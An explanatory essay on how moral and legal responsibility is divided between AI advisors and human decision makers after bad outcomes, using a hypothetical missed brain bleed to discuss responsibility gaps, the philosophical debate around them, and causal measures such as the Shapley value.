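# How responsibility is divided between AI advisors and human decision makers after bad outcomes

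## Advice, decisions and the kinds of responsibility

An AI advisor is a system that recommends or flags something while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use AI advisors to help read scans, and employers, lenders, welfare offices, police forces and courts use them too (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, *Computer Says No*, 2021). When someone comes to harm after such a decision, the person who decided, the company that built the system and the institution that deployed it may share the responsibility. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out how to divide it, but they often mean different things by "responsibility". Most of the evidence comes from medicine. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*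 (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), which lists unclear accountability among four gaps in the rules for American hospitals.

### A missed brain bleed

A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms that could be a stroke. Some strokes come from a clot that blocks a blood vessel in the brain, others from a vessel that bleeds. A standard drug for the first kind, t-PA, dissolves clots and can make a bleed worse, so the treating physician orders a CT scan before giving it, as *2026 guideline for the early management of patients with acute ischemic stroke* (Prabhakaran et al., 2026) recommends. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees the flag, examines the images and reports no bleeding. The physician gives t-PA. The patient did have a bleed, suffers irreversible brain damage, and sues the radiologist.

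Researchers at Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall invented this patient for experiments with mock jurors, whose verdicts bear on when a doctor counts as negligent. The facts above come from the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* and from AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet. The team chose radiology because AI is further along there than in other areas of medicine, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. It used a hypothetical case because most real malpractice claims settle privately.

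Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) includes three versions of the case. In one there is no AI, in another the AI also misses the bleed, and in the third the AI finds it. The patient, the bleed and the radiologist's mistaken report are the same in all three, so something about the advice must explain any difference in the radiologist's responsibility.

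### Four combinations of advice and response

Advice can be right or wrong, and the decision maker can follow it or override it. In every row below, the radiologist reports no bleed, the physician gives t-PA and the patient ends up with brain damage.

| Advice and response | What happened | Where the harm came from | Complaint against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | No bleed on the scan; the AI raised no flag | t-PA caused a bleed of its own | None about the reading |
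| Right, overridden | A bleed; the AI flagged it | t-PA made the bleed worse | Dismissed a correct warning |
| Wrong, followed | A bleed; the AI raised no flag | t-PA made the bleed worse | Missed the bleed, perhaps by leaning on the machine |
| Wrong, overridden | No bleed; the AI flagged a harmless fleck of calcium | t-PA caused a bleed of its own | Ignored a warning, though the warning was false |

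All four cases can end in harm because t-PA raises the odds of a dangerous bleed even in the right patient. *Efficacy and Safety of Intravenous Thrombolysis Beyond 4.5 Hours in Ischemic Stroke* found this increase in pooled studies of patients who received such drugs late. In two of the cases, the radiologist read the scan correctly and the patient was unlucky. People may blame the radiologist anyway because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. A radiologist who rightly overrode a false flag is in an especially awkward position, since a later scan will show blood and the flag will seem to have been right.

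A radiologist can't avoid doing harm by deferring to every flag, because wrongly reporting a bleed also harms patients. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) describes t-PA as a mainstay of stroke treatment within the first 4.5 hours. If the radiologist follows a false flag, the physician withholds the drug from a patient who needed it. False flags are common, and *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* reports that calcium deposits, normal blood vessels and image artifacts all set off the software. The patient also goes without t-PA if the AI rightly raises no flag and the radiologist reports a bleed that isn't there. The complaint in both cases is excessive caution, which is easier to overlook because the damage looks like the ordinary course of a stroke.

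The radiologist also does not know which row of the table applies. At the time, the radiologist has a scan, perhaps a flag, and a physician waiting. Whether the advice was right becomes clear only later, and the radiologist controls only how carefully to look and what to report.

A person who followed an AI's advice may or may not have depended on it. Suppose one radiologist reads a scan carefully, finds nothing, and sees that the AI hasn't flagged anything either. Another sees that there is no flag and barely looks at the scan. Both reports agree with the AI, but only the second radiologist relied on it and can be accused of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An outside observer may find it hard to tell the two apart.

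It is also unclear whether a missing flag counts as advice. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a brain-bleed detector called Scaida BrainCT-ICH as triage and notification software, which helps a department decide which scans to read first. The entry for a tool of this kind on a website of the software firm Innolitics includes the restriction that it is not for ruling out a bleed. On paper, then, a radiologist who takes "no flag" to mean "no bleed" has used such a tool for something its maker disclaimed, though it is easy to see how this happens in a busy department.

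### Advice and delegation

When a machine only advises, nothing happens to the patient until a person acts, whereas under delegation the machine acts itself and a person at most supervises it. Much of what follows about blame depends on this distinction, though real systems fall along a range between the two.

American medicine has an official version of that range in *CPT Appendix S*, part of the American Medical Association's code set for medical services, which classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. An editorial panel clarified the scheme in May 2026. Assistive software supplies relevant data for the doctor to interpret, without a score or a conclusion. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, that informs the doctor's decision. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement, and it has three levels. At Level I,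 the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must accept or reject it. At Level II, the software acts unless someone cancels the action in time. At Level III, it starts treatment by itself and continues until a doctor steps in.

The label "autonomous" is a little misleading at Level I, because the software reasons alone but can't act alone, so it is still an advisor. The important division for responsibility is between Level I and Level II, because the effect of doing nothing changes there. If the doctor is inattentive, the patient goes untreated at Level I, but at Level II the machine treats the patient. The natural complaint against the doctor also changes, from "you accepted bad advice" to "you failed to stop it".

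Most familiar systems advise rather than decide. A sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may be developing a dangerous reaction to infection, and they decide what to do. Credit scores likewise inform a loan officer's decision, and scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending inform a judge's. An imaging flag is advice about the diagnosis, but if it also moves a scan up the queue, the software has decided by itself which patient waits. Treatment recommenders come closer to making the decision, since a doctor may have little left to do except agree.

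A chatbot's role depends on how it is used. When it answers a doctor's question about a dose, it is a treatment recommender. When it drafts a clinical note for a doctor to correct and sign, it fits what Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, call a propose-and-verify workflow. If a developer connects the underlying language model to outside tools, it can carry out long tasks with little supervision, which is delegation.

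A job description doesn't settle how much of a decision a person really makes. Adensamer and colleagues point out that employers who bring in AI advisors expect staff to decide faster while also checking suggestions they may only partly understand. A loan officer with thirty seconds per file formally has the power to override a credit score, but in practice the lender has delegated the decision to the score and the officer only signs it.

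### The parties

The radiologist and the treating physician were both decision makers in the scan case. The physician ordered the scan, read the report and gave the drug. The two doctors received different information, and the physician may not have seen the flag that the radiologist saw.

The developer also contributed to the outcome by training the system, choosing how readily it would raise a flag and writing the instructions. The hospital, as the deployer, bought the tool, decided where it fits in the working day and trained (or didn't train) the staff. Regulators let the product onto the market. Adensamer and colleagues stress that the staff who use a system usually have no say in whether to adopt it, yet keep the final responsibility for the decisions. With so many contributors, it becomes hard to trace an outcome fairly to any one individual, which philosophers call the problem of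 many hands.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot bear moral responsibility or liability. They say it cannot be liable because no legal system treats an AI as a person, and cannot be morally responsible because it cannot choose to act differently and so is not a voluntary actor. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion about moral responsibility because AI lacks consciousness or understanding. So "the AI got it wrong" may correctly explain how the harm came about without telling anyone whom to blame or who should pay. Porter and colleagues consider talk of handing moral responsibility over to the machine illegitimate, and sometimes a way for companies and managers to shed their own.

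### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. He blamed the winter storms, and a storm can be responsible in this causal sense. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Most writers on AI use some version of Hart's distinctions.

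Causal responsibility concerns how far a party's act or error contributed to the harm, whether or not anyone was at fault. Porter and colleagues require only that a party be *a* cause, not the main one. They suggest testing whether the party's contribution was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were enough for the result. In the version where the AI flags the bleed, the radiologist is a cause. The bleed, the report of no bleed and a physician who acts on reports were together enough to bring about the damage, and the other two would not have been enough without the report. The AI's correct flag did not contribute to the damage. In the version where the AI misses the bleed, whether it is a cause depends on whether its silence influenced the radiologist at all.

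Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. A radiologist is responsible for reading the scan properly, and the hospital for choosing a suitable tool and monitoring its errors. Porter and colleagues add that, to be assigned fairly, a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A hospital that tells radiologists to re-examine every flagged scan while cutting the time per scan violates the last condition.

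Moral responsibility means being open to justified blame or praise for what one did. Besides causation, it usually requires control and knowledge. In examples from *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), someone who knocks over a valuable vase because a running child shoved them, or because they had no way of knowing it was there, has helped to cause the breakage but deserves no blame. A blameless person can still owe an explanation. A driver who damages a parked car owes its owner one even if the steering failed without warning. The radiologist likewise owes the patient an account of how the report came to be wrong, and a good account may remove the blame.

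Liability is a legal duty to compensate, or exposure to legal punishment. It often follows blame but does not have to.

The scan case shows that these kinds of responsibility can occur separately. The treating physician gave the drug that did the damage, and so is the most directly causally responsible. But the physician relied on a specialist's report and had no reason to doubt it, so the knowledge condition fails and blame seems out of place. Suppose the hospital had also asked a manager to check the AI's error rate every month, and the manager never did. The manager failed in that role, but if the AI correctly flagged this patient's bleed, the missed checks did not cause the harm. A radiologist who signs off a scan without opening it deserves criticism for carelessness even if the patient has no bleed and no harm results.

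Liability can also exist without causation. A hospital may have to pay for its employee's mistake, and *What's my role?* (2024) states that such vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution from the party who bears it. This seems to conflict with Porter and colleagues, who list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability. The two views are consistent if, for purposes of liability, the employee's act counts as the employer's.

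Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody fails. A bleed might be so faint that a careful radiologist and an AI both miss it, even though the developer tested the AI thoroughly and the hospital chose and monitored it sensibly. Several parties may have helped to cause the damage, and the law may or may not make one of them pay. The patient's family will probably feel that someone is to blame, but it isn't clear that anyone is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they disagree about whether an AI that only advises can create one.

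## Whether an AI advisor leaves a gap in moral responsibility

Blame usually requires both control and knowledge. *Artificial intelligence in health care* traces these conditions back to Aristotle and adds that losing control excuses people only if they weren't reckless in losing it, and ignorance only if it wasn't negligent.

Some philosophers think that AI can create a responsibility gap by taking away control or knowledge from everyone involved, through no fault of theirs.

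### Matthias's argument

This idea goes back to Andreas Matthias, who in *The responsibility gap* (2004) started from ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns their house down with a candle, it's their own fault, but if the candle explodes, it's the manufacturer's. Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

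1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so the manufacturer can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The operator can't either, because nobody can read those rules off the machine, and it may work too fast or have too much information for anyone to supervise it.
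4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their best level, but the elevator has to make mistakes on the way there. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one can be held responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

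Matthias's medical example is closer to advice. A program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, and its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very rare. A healthy person who gets a cancer diagnosis is harmed by that choice, though it was the best one available. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this the trivial solution and rejects it because the program was for remote places without an expert. A hospital with an AI advisor has an expert, so it has already adopted this solution.

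That may not be enough to close the gap. Matthias also thought that people can't supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over them, and a radiologist who disagrees with a system that is usually right is in roughly that position.

The premise about learning fits medical advisors less well. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) note in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, a diagnostic system trains on well-established cases before doctors apply it to new ones, so its rules may not change while a hospital uses it. The argument then rests on opacity, since developers can measure how often such a system is right but often can't explain why it labeled a particular scan as it did.

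### The argument applied to advice

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, imagine a radiologist who suspects from an X-ray that a tumor is malignant. An AI with a better record reports with high confidence that it is benign. Perhaps having disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, the radiologist follows its advice and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumor is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have stood by the correct diagnosis.

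Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, discusses the gap argument for cases like this one, in which a human always makes the final decision. Applied to the radiologist, it looks like this:

1. The radiologist deserves blame for the death only if they had both control and knowledge.
2. They had control, since they could have recommended the biopsy anyway. But they couldn't inspect the reasons behind the AI's diagnosis, so they couldn't tell that this was one of its rare mistakes.
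3. The developer couldn't have known that either.
4. Nobody can fairly blame the AI.
5. So the death seems to call for blame that no one deserves.

In Matthias's version, the problem was mostly a lack of control. Here the radiologist has at least formal control, though a hurried doctor may have less in practice, and the argument depends on what the radiologist needed to know.

### What a doctor needs to know

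Doctors have long relied on things they can't explain. The ethicist Alex London, cited by Lang and colleagues, points out that nobody fully understands how some common drugs work, and that an experienced doctor's overall impression of a patient is often hard to explain. Giubilini describes the philosopher Daniel Tigard's similar view that we hold people responsible for their decisions even though biases they don't know they have influence them. Matthias himself noticed that people are opaque too, writing that they invented examinations and psychological tests because they can't look inside each other's heads.

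If this is right, a doctor needs to know an AI's track record but not its inner workings. Matthias replied that a statistic is "not a guarantee against errors" and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But that standard is too strict, because drugs and blood tests don't come with guarantees either. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a thousand knows enough to be responsible for recommending it, even without knowing which patient will die.

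A track record can also help the radiologist decide what to do about a disagreement. Suppose that when the two disagree, the AI is right nine times out of ten. The tumor is then probably benign, but there is a one in ten chance that it's malignant, which may well be enough to justify a biopsy. So the radiologist could reasonably accept the AI's diagnosis and still recommend the biopsy, and could work this out without knowing how the AI works. If skipping the biopsy was a bad bet, the radiologist could have known that, and there is no gap in responsibility. If the AI is right 999 times out of 1,000, skipping the biopsy was probably a good bet and the patient was very unlucky.

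A doctor may know how often an opaque AI is wrong but not which patients it is likely to be wrong about, which Lang and colleagues call an anticipatory gap. By contrast, doctors know to distrust a potassium reading when red blood cells in the sample are damaged, because the damage makes the reading too high. Lang and colleagues also describe an explanatory gap, because the doctor can't tell a patient why the AI reached its conclusion. This matters if informed consent includes a right to hear the reasons for a diagnosis.

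These losses are real, but they don't show that the doctor had too little knowledge to be responsible. A doctor who can't give the AI's reasons can still give their own reasons for relying on it. The doctors interviewed for *Many roads lead to Rome* wanted roughly what this requires, which was some general information about a system's suggestion and the power to overrule it. They didn't insist on understanding how the system reached the suggestion. Less reassuringly, they cared more about feeling in control than about being in control.

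### When nobody was careless

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can't control or predict, without trying to identify the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, even though she couldn't have foreseen exactly what it would do. The same goes for a developer who skips testing, a hospital that ignores reports of errors and a radiologist who barely looks at the scan. So a responsibility gap can plausibly arise only when everyone took due care.

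Königs then challenges believers in the gap to name behavior that the machine's autonomy excuses, meaning behavior that is blameless with an autonomous system but would deserve blame with a conventional one. Such behavior is hard to find when the system gives advice. If the radiologist in the tumor case is blameless, they would be just as blameless for trusting a lab test with the same record. They are excused because it was reasonable to rely on the advice, and it matters little that the advice came from an AI.

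Lang and colleagues object that such replies assume that meeting the medical standard of care is morally enough. They have a point about new tools, since doctors may not yet have worked out how to use them carefully. But Giubilini points out that anyone who thinks the radiologist owed the patient more has to say what it was, such as a minimum level of diagnostic accuracy, or more time and money for each patient. If such a duty exists and the hospital didn't provide for it, the hospital is at fault and there is still no gap in responsibility. If there is no such duty, it isn't clear what anyone failed to do.

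If only careful people escape blame, everyone still has a reason to be careful. This greatly weakens Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's fear that people who can escape blame will put less effort into preventing harm.

### Whether an AI can answer for itself

Almost everyone in this debate agrees with Porter and colleagues that an AI can't bear moral responsibility. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that language models only imitate ethical reasoning. Giubilini adds that AI tools have no intentions that express a system of values, and can't feel ashamed or suffer punishment.

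Chatbots make it a little less obvious that an AI advisor can't be responsible for its advice, because a chatbot can give reasons for its advice and apologize when the advice turns out to be wrong. But those reasons may not be what produced the advice. And an apology normally assures the injured person that someone regrets the harm and means to act differently. If critics are right that AI holds no values and can't keep promises, a chatbot's apology gives no such assurance. A future system that did hold values and could keep its promises might be different.

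A present-day AI also cannot make amends. The developer or the hospital has to pay any compensation, and the developer has to retrain the system. Retraining may make errors rarer overall, but Lang and colleagues point out that if the system is opaque, nobody can find out why it misread a particular scan or instruct it not to misread similar ones.

### Responsibility abundance

One reply to the gap argument is that plenty of humans can be held responsible. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that companies whose software is meant to influence treatment take on a duty of care to patients, much as doctors do, and share the blame if they breach it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for the result. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) use the example of an AI-driven "digital tumor board" and conclude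 that responsibility becomes diffuse, with several agents as candidates for it.

If one of these people was careless, this reply works and the blame is familiar. If they were all careful, the reply needs a sense of responsibility that doesn't depend on fault. Kiener (2024) provides one in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but he would be callous to say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgment and an account of what happened. By contrast, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no explanation, in Kiener's view, because they had no obligation to guard against breaking vases.

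In the tumor case, the radiologist, the hospital and the developer all have to answer for the death because each contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against misdiagnosis. Kiener calls this responsibility abundance. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks when more people share it. If two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim, both are fully responsible for the death. When several contributions were needed to produce the harm, as is more common with AI, some people may have a stronger obligation to answer for it than others, but even those who contributed little still have one.

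Kiener thinks this abundance of responsibility creates its own problem, because it's impractical to hold everyone answerable and unjust to pick out a few people arbitrarily. The problem seems milder for medical advice than in his self-driving car examples, where engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed. A patient's family usually deals with one hospital and already has a relationship with the doctor. The hospital can put the family's questions to the company that supplied the AI.

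A more serious objection is that the family may want someone to blame, not just answers. Kiener replies that a gap requires a need for responsibility as well as a lack of it, and asks what blame would add if everyone involved answered properly. Part of this dispute is about what "responsible" means. A careful radiologist, hospital and developer leave a gap if it means deserving blame, but not if it means owing an answer. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and needs splitting in two. But the dispute is also about whether injured people are entitled to a culprit as well as an explanation. The lorry driver case suggests that they aren't, since the child's parents have no right to a culprit if the driver wasn't guilty.

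### Taking responsibility without fault

Lang and colleagues believe that AI does create gaps, and they want the people involved to fill them voluntarily. The hospital and its doctors would take responsibility for explaining the AI's advice to patients and accounting for harm afterwards, and developers would do the same for anticipating and correcting errors. In the tumor case, the radiologist would apologize to the patient and explain that they had relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that this had caused grave harm. The hospital would help with the patient's losses even if it didn't regard the error as malpractice, and the developer would use the error to improve the system.

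On one view, blameless people should take responsibility for a bad outcome because everyone involved chose to build or use the AI knowing that it would sometimes be wrong in ways they couldn't foresee. This view implies that refusing to take responsibility is wrong but not blameworthy, which is an odd combination. If these people knowingly exposed a patient to a risk, it seems simpler to say that they owe the patient something.

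In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether people could make themselves responsible just by saying so. Critics of such views objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. He later answered that the people involved were answerable all along, and that by stepping forward they let others hold them to account without singling them out arbitrarily.

In practice, patients may treat a doctor's apology as an admission of fault and sue. Lang and colleagues reply that an AI that reduces errors should also reduce doctors' exposure to lawsuits. That may be true on average, but it doesn't help a doctor who is sued after apologizing.

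### Harms that are nobody's fault

Matthias himself accepted that some losses are nobody's fault. For example, nobody is responsible if a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician steers it from Earth, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Society bears the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that people accept that bridges sometimes collapse despite reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think the same can apply to AI if society reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and tolerates only the failures that technology makes unavoidable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while for AI this is still in dispute. That is a good reason not to call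 an AI's mistake blameless too quickly, but it also suggests blaming whoever put the AI into use before finding out what precautions would be reasonable.

Another worry is that it is disrespectful to let people die when no one can be responsible for their deaths. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes this argument about autonomous weapons, claiming that we owe it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for killing them. Königs replies that there are many ways to show respect and that the best one is to avoid killing civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons. His reply is stronger in medicine, where the aim is to help the person at risk. If an AI advisor prevents many missed cancers, most patients would presumably choose the lower risk over the assurance of having someone to blame.

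### A human consultant who gives the same advice

Suppose a senior colleague, rather than an AI, tells the radiologist that the tumor is benign, with the same confidence and track record as the AI. The radiologist follows the advice and the patient dies. The radiologist has the same evidence and does the same thing in both cases, so they should get the same amount of blame, if any.

If a consultant thought carefully but was wrong, nobody should blame them either, so replacing them with an AI doesn't remove any blame. But it removes someone who could explain why they thought this tumor was benign. The developer can answer for how well the AI performs in general, but nobody at the company made a judgment about this patient.

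If a usually excellent consultant misreads an X-ray because they glanced at it while talking on the phone, they deserve much of the blame. When a well-tested AI misreads an X-ray, the mistake isn't negligence, because it is part of an error rate that the developer measured and the hospital accepted. People can deserve blame for the error rate, for example if the developer understated it or the hospital ignored signs that it was higher among its own patients. But if the rate was low and the developer reported it honestly, nobody deserves the share of the blame that the consultant would have.

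The radiologist's blame should depend on what the radiologist knew and did, not on being the only human left. Lang and colleagues find it strange to blame the human for everything by a process of elimination when the human and the AI worked out the answer together. And if responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided, the consultant's share doesn't have to go to anyone. People still seem inclined to give it to the radiologist. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people put more responsibility on a human who works with an AI than on one who works with another human.

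Working with an AI can still change what the radiologist ought to do. They could ask a colleague why the tumor looked benign, or mention something worrying in the patient's history and see whether the colleague reconsidered. Many imaging tools don't allow this, so a radiologist who strongly disagrees with one may need to ask another person to look. But a hospital may have much better evidence about an AI's error rate than about any consultant's, which makes it easier to justify relying on the AI.

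## Measuring how much each party caused

Kiener thinks people who contributed more to a harm may have a stronger obligation to answer for it, and hardly anyone would blame a person who contributed nothing. Applying either idea requires a measure of how much each party contributed. Lawyers, computer scientists and engineers have developed several, which can give very different numbers for the same case.

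### The but-for test

An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the stroke case, the radiologist's report of no bleed is a but-for cause, because the physician would not have given t-PA if the radiologist had reported a bleed. The decision maker's act is nearly always a but-for cause, since an advisor can't act by itself.

Bad advice is a but-for cause of the outcome only if the decision maker would have heeded better advice. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both miss a bleed on a scan. If a flag from the AI would have made the radiologist look again and find the bleed, the missing flag is a but-for cause too. If the radiologist habitually ignores flags, it isn't, however bad the software's mistake was. It can be impossible to know which is true, because the flag never appeared and a radiologist facing a lawsuit has a reason to believe it would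 have helped.

The but-for test gives only a yes or no for each possible cause, so it can't assign percentages. If the report and the missing flag are both but-for causes, avoiding either one would have prevented the harm to the patient, but the test can't show that one was 70% of the cause and the other 30%.

The but-for test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough without the other. In Kiener's example of the two assassins, neither bullet is a but-for cause of the death, since the other would have killed the victim anyway. Porter and colleagues' test avoids this problem because each bullet is a necessary element in a set of conditions that was enough to kill. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) compares a legal version of that test, the NESS test, with his own definition of causation. But the NESS test doesn't yield percentages either, because an act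 can only pass or fail it.

### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, proposed scoring an act's responsibility for an outcome from 0 to 1. An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0. Any other act scores 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who backed the candidate scores 1.

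Imagine a hospital where the physician gives t-PA only if a radiologist and an AI, working separately, both report no bleed. Two kinds of harm are possible:

- The patient has a bleed and both miss it. The harm needed both errors, so correcting either one would have prevented it. For each error k is 0, and each scores 1.
- The patient has no bleed but both report one, and the patient goes without the drug. Either error was enough. The radiologist's error becomes decisive only if the AI's is corrected first, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

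These scores aren't shares of responsibility. They add up to 2 in the first case, because a score of 1 means only that the party could have prevented the harm alone. They also fall as more people make the same mistake. If a report of a bleed from any one of ten readers was enough to stop the drug, and all ten wrongly reported one, each would score 1/10, though none of them read the scan any better than a reader who made that mistake alone.

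A party's score also depends on timing. Suppose the AI's false flag arrives first, the physician cancels the drug, and the radiologist's equally mistaken report arrives an hour later. The radiologist then scores 0, like the child in Chockler and Halpern's example whose rock reaches a bottle that another child has already shattered. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to this kind of result. They argue that if two assassins shoot at the same person, it shouldn't matter whose bullet lands first. They are probably right about blame, since the late radiologist read the scan just as badly, but the late report made no difference to the patient.

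Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the responsibility score that a person should have expected before acting. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The result depends on whose beliefs go into the calculation. A doctor who gives a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of 0 if the calculation uses the doctor's own beliefs, and a high one if it uses the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature.

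All of these scores require knowing what would have happened if someone had acted differently. This is feasible for software. *FunnelAudit* (2026), for example, applies the score to recommender systems by replaying a recommendation with different settings at each stage. Researchers can't replay a radiologist's decision this way once the radiologist has learned the result.

### Shares that add up

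The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides harm into shares that always sum to the total. The calculation starts with everyone acting correctly and introduces the errors one at a time. Each party's share is the harm its error adds, averaged over every possible order.

The Shapley value gives each party the average harm its error adds across the two possible orders of the errors. If the harm requires both errors, the second one adds all of it. Each party's error comes second in one of the two orders, so each party gets 1/2. If either error is enough, the first one adds all the harm, and each party again gets 1/2. The Shapley value is therefore the same in both cases, but the degree of responsibility differs.

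The parties' shares become unequal when they have different roles. Suppose the developer's software misses a bleed, and the hospital has misconfigured its system so that no flag would have reached the radiologist anyway. The radiologist reads the scan carelessly and misses the bleed, but would have caught it with a flag. The harm required the radiologist's error and at least one of the other two.

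| Errors needed for the harm | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the radiologist's and the AI's | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Either the radiologist's or the AI's | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| The radiologist's, plus the developer's or the hospital's | Radiologist 1, developer 1/2, hospital 1/2 | Radiologist 2/3, developer 1/6, hospital 1/6 |

Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame. It is the only method that meets the paper's three conditions: the shares sum to the group's total, they don't depend on anyone's name, and a party that adds more blame to every group gets at least as large a share.

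Their version also considers how hard it would have been to act differently. In one example, a seven-member committee votes down a bill that everyone thinks should pass, and the group's total blame is 0.390. A member who voted no gets 0.073 of this if changing her vote would have been hard and 0.120 if it would have been easy. By the same reasoning, a radiologist whose hospital demands a written justification for every override should get a smaller share than one who can override with a click.

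The most debatable condition is that the shares must sum to the whole. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper's comparison of some group wrongs to a stew, whose flavor comes from the combination and can't be divided among the ingredients. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) describes a rival method that satisfies a fairness condition the Shapley value violates, but its shares need not sum to the whole. A court dividing a fixed sum of money needs shares that add up to that sum. Ferey and Dehez, whom Friedenberg and Halpern cite, found that Shapley shares fit some earlier rulings in cases where several people's successive acts caused damage.

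### The chance that the AI made the difference

In practice, people usually know only how often errors happen. A hypothetical radiologist misses 30% of bleeds when working alone, 5% when an AI correctly flags them, and 40% when the AI fails to flag them. Automation bias could produce such a pattern. If the AI fails to flag a patient's bleed and the radiologist misses it, how likely is it that the AI's error caused the miss?

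A common formula for the share of bad outcomes due to a suspected cause is (p1 − p0)/p1, where p1 is the risk with the cause and p0 is the risk without it. For example, a radiologist might miss 400 of 1,000 bleeds that an AI did not flag. If the radiologist would have missed 300 working alone, the AI's failure to flag the bleeds accounts for 100 of the 400 misses, or 25%. If the comparison is instead with an AI that flagged every bleed, and the radiologist would then have missed 50, the failure accounts for 350 of the 400, or 87.5%.

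A correct report from the radiologist would have prevented all 400 misses, so by the same formula the radiologist's mistake accounts for 100% of them, not the remaining 75% or 12.5%.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that the formula gives the probability that the harm would not have happened without the cause, but only under two assumptions. One is no confounding, meaning that no other factor affects both the cause and the harm. This is doubtful here, because an AI is more likely to be silent about faint bleeds, which radiologists also tend to miss. If the radiologist working alone would have missed 38% of the bleeds that the AI missed, the silence accounts for only 5% of the misses. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to show radiologists the same scans with and without the flag.

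The other assumption is that the suspected cause never prevents the harm. But some radiologists may distrust a silent AI and look harder. If the silence led radiologists to catch 50 bleeds they would otherwise have missed, it must have caused 150 of the 400 misses rather than 100, which raises its share to 37.5%. Without this assumption, the formula gives only a minimum, and the true probability in this example could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) generalizes these limits to cases where the same circumstances can lead to different outcomes, as when a radiologist reads the same scan differently on two days.

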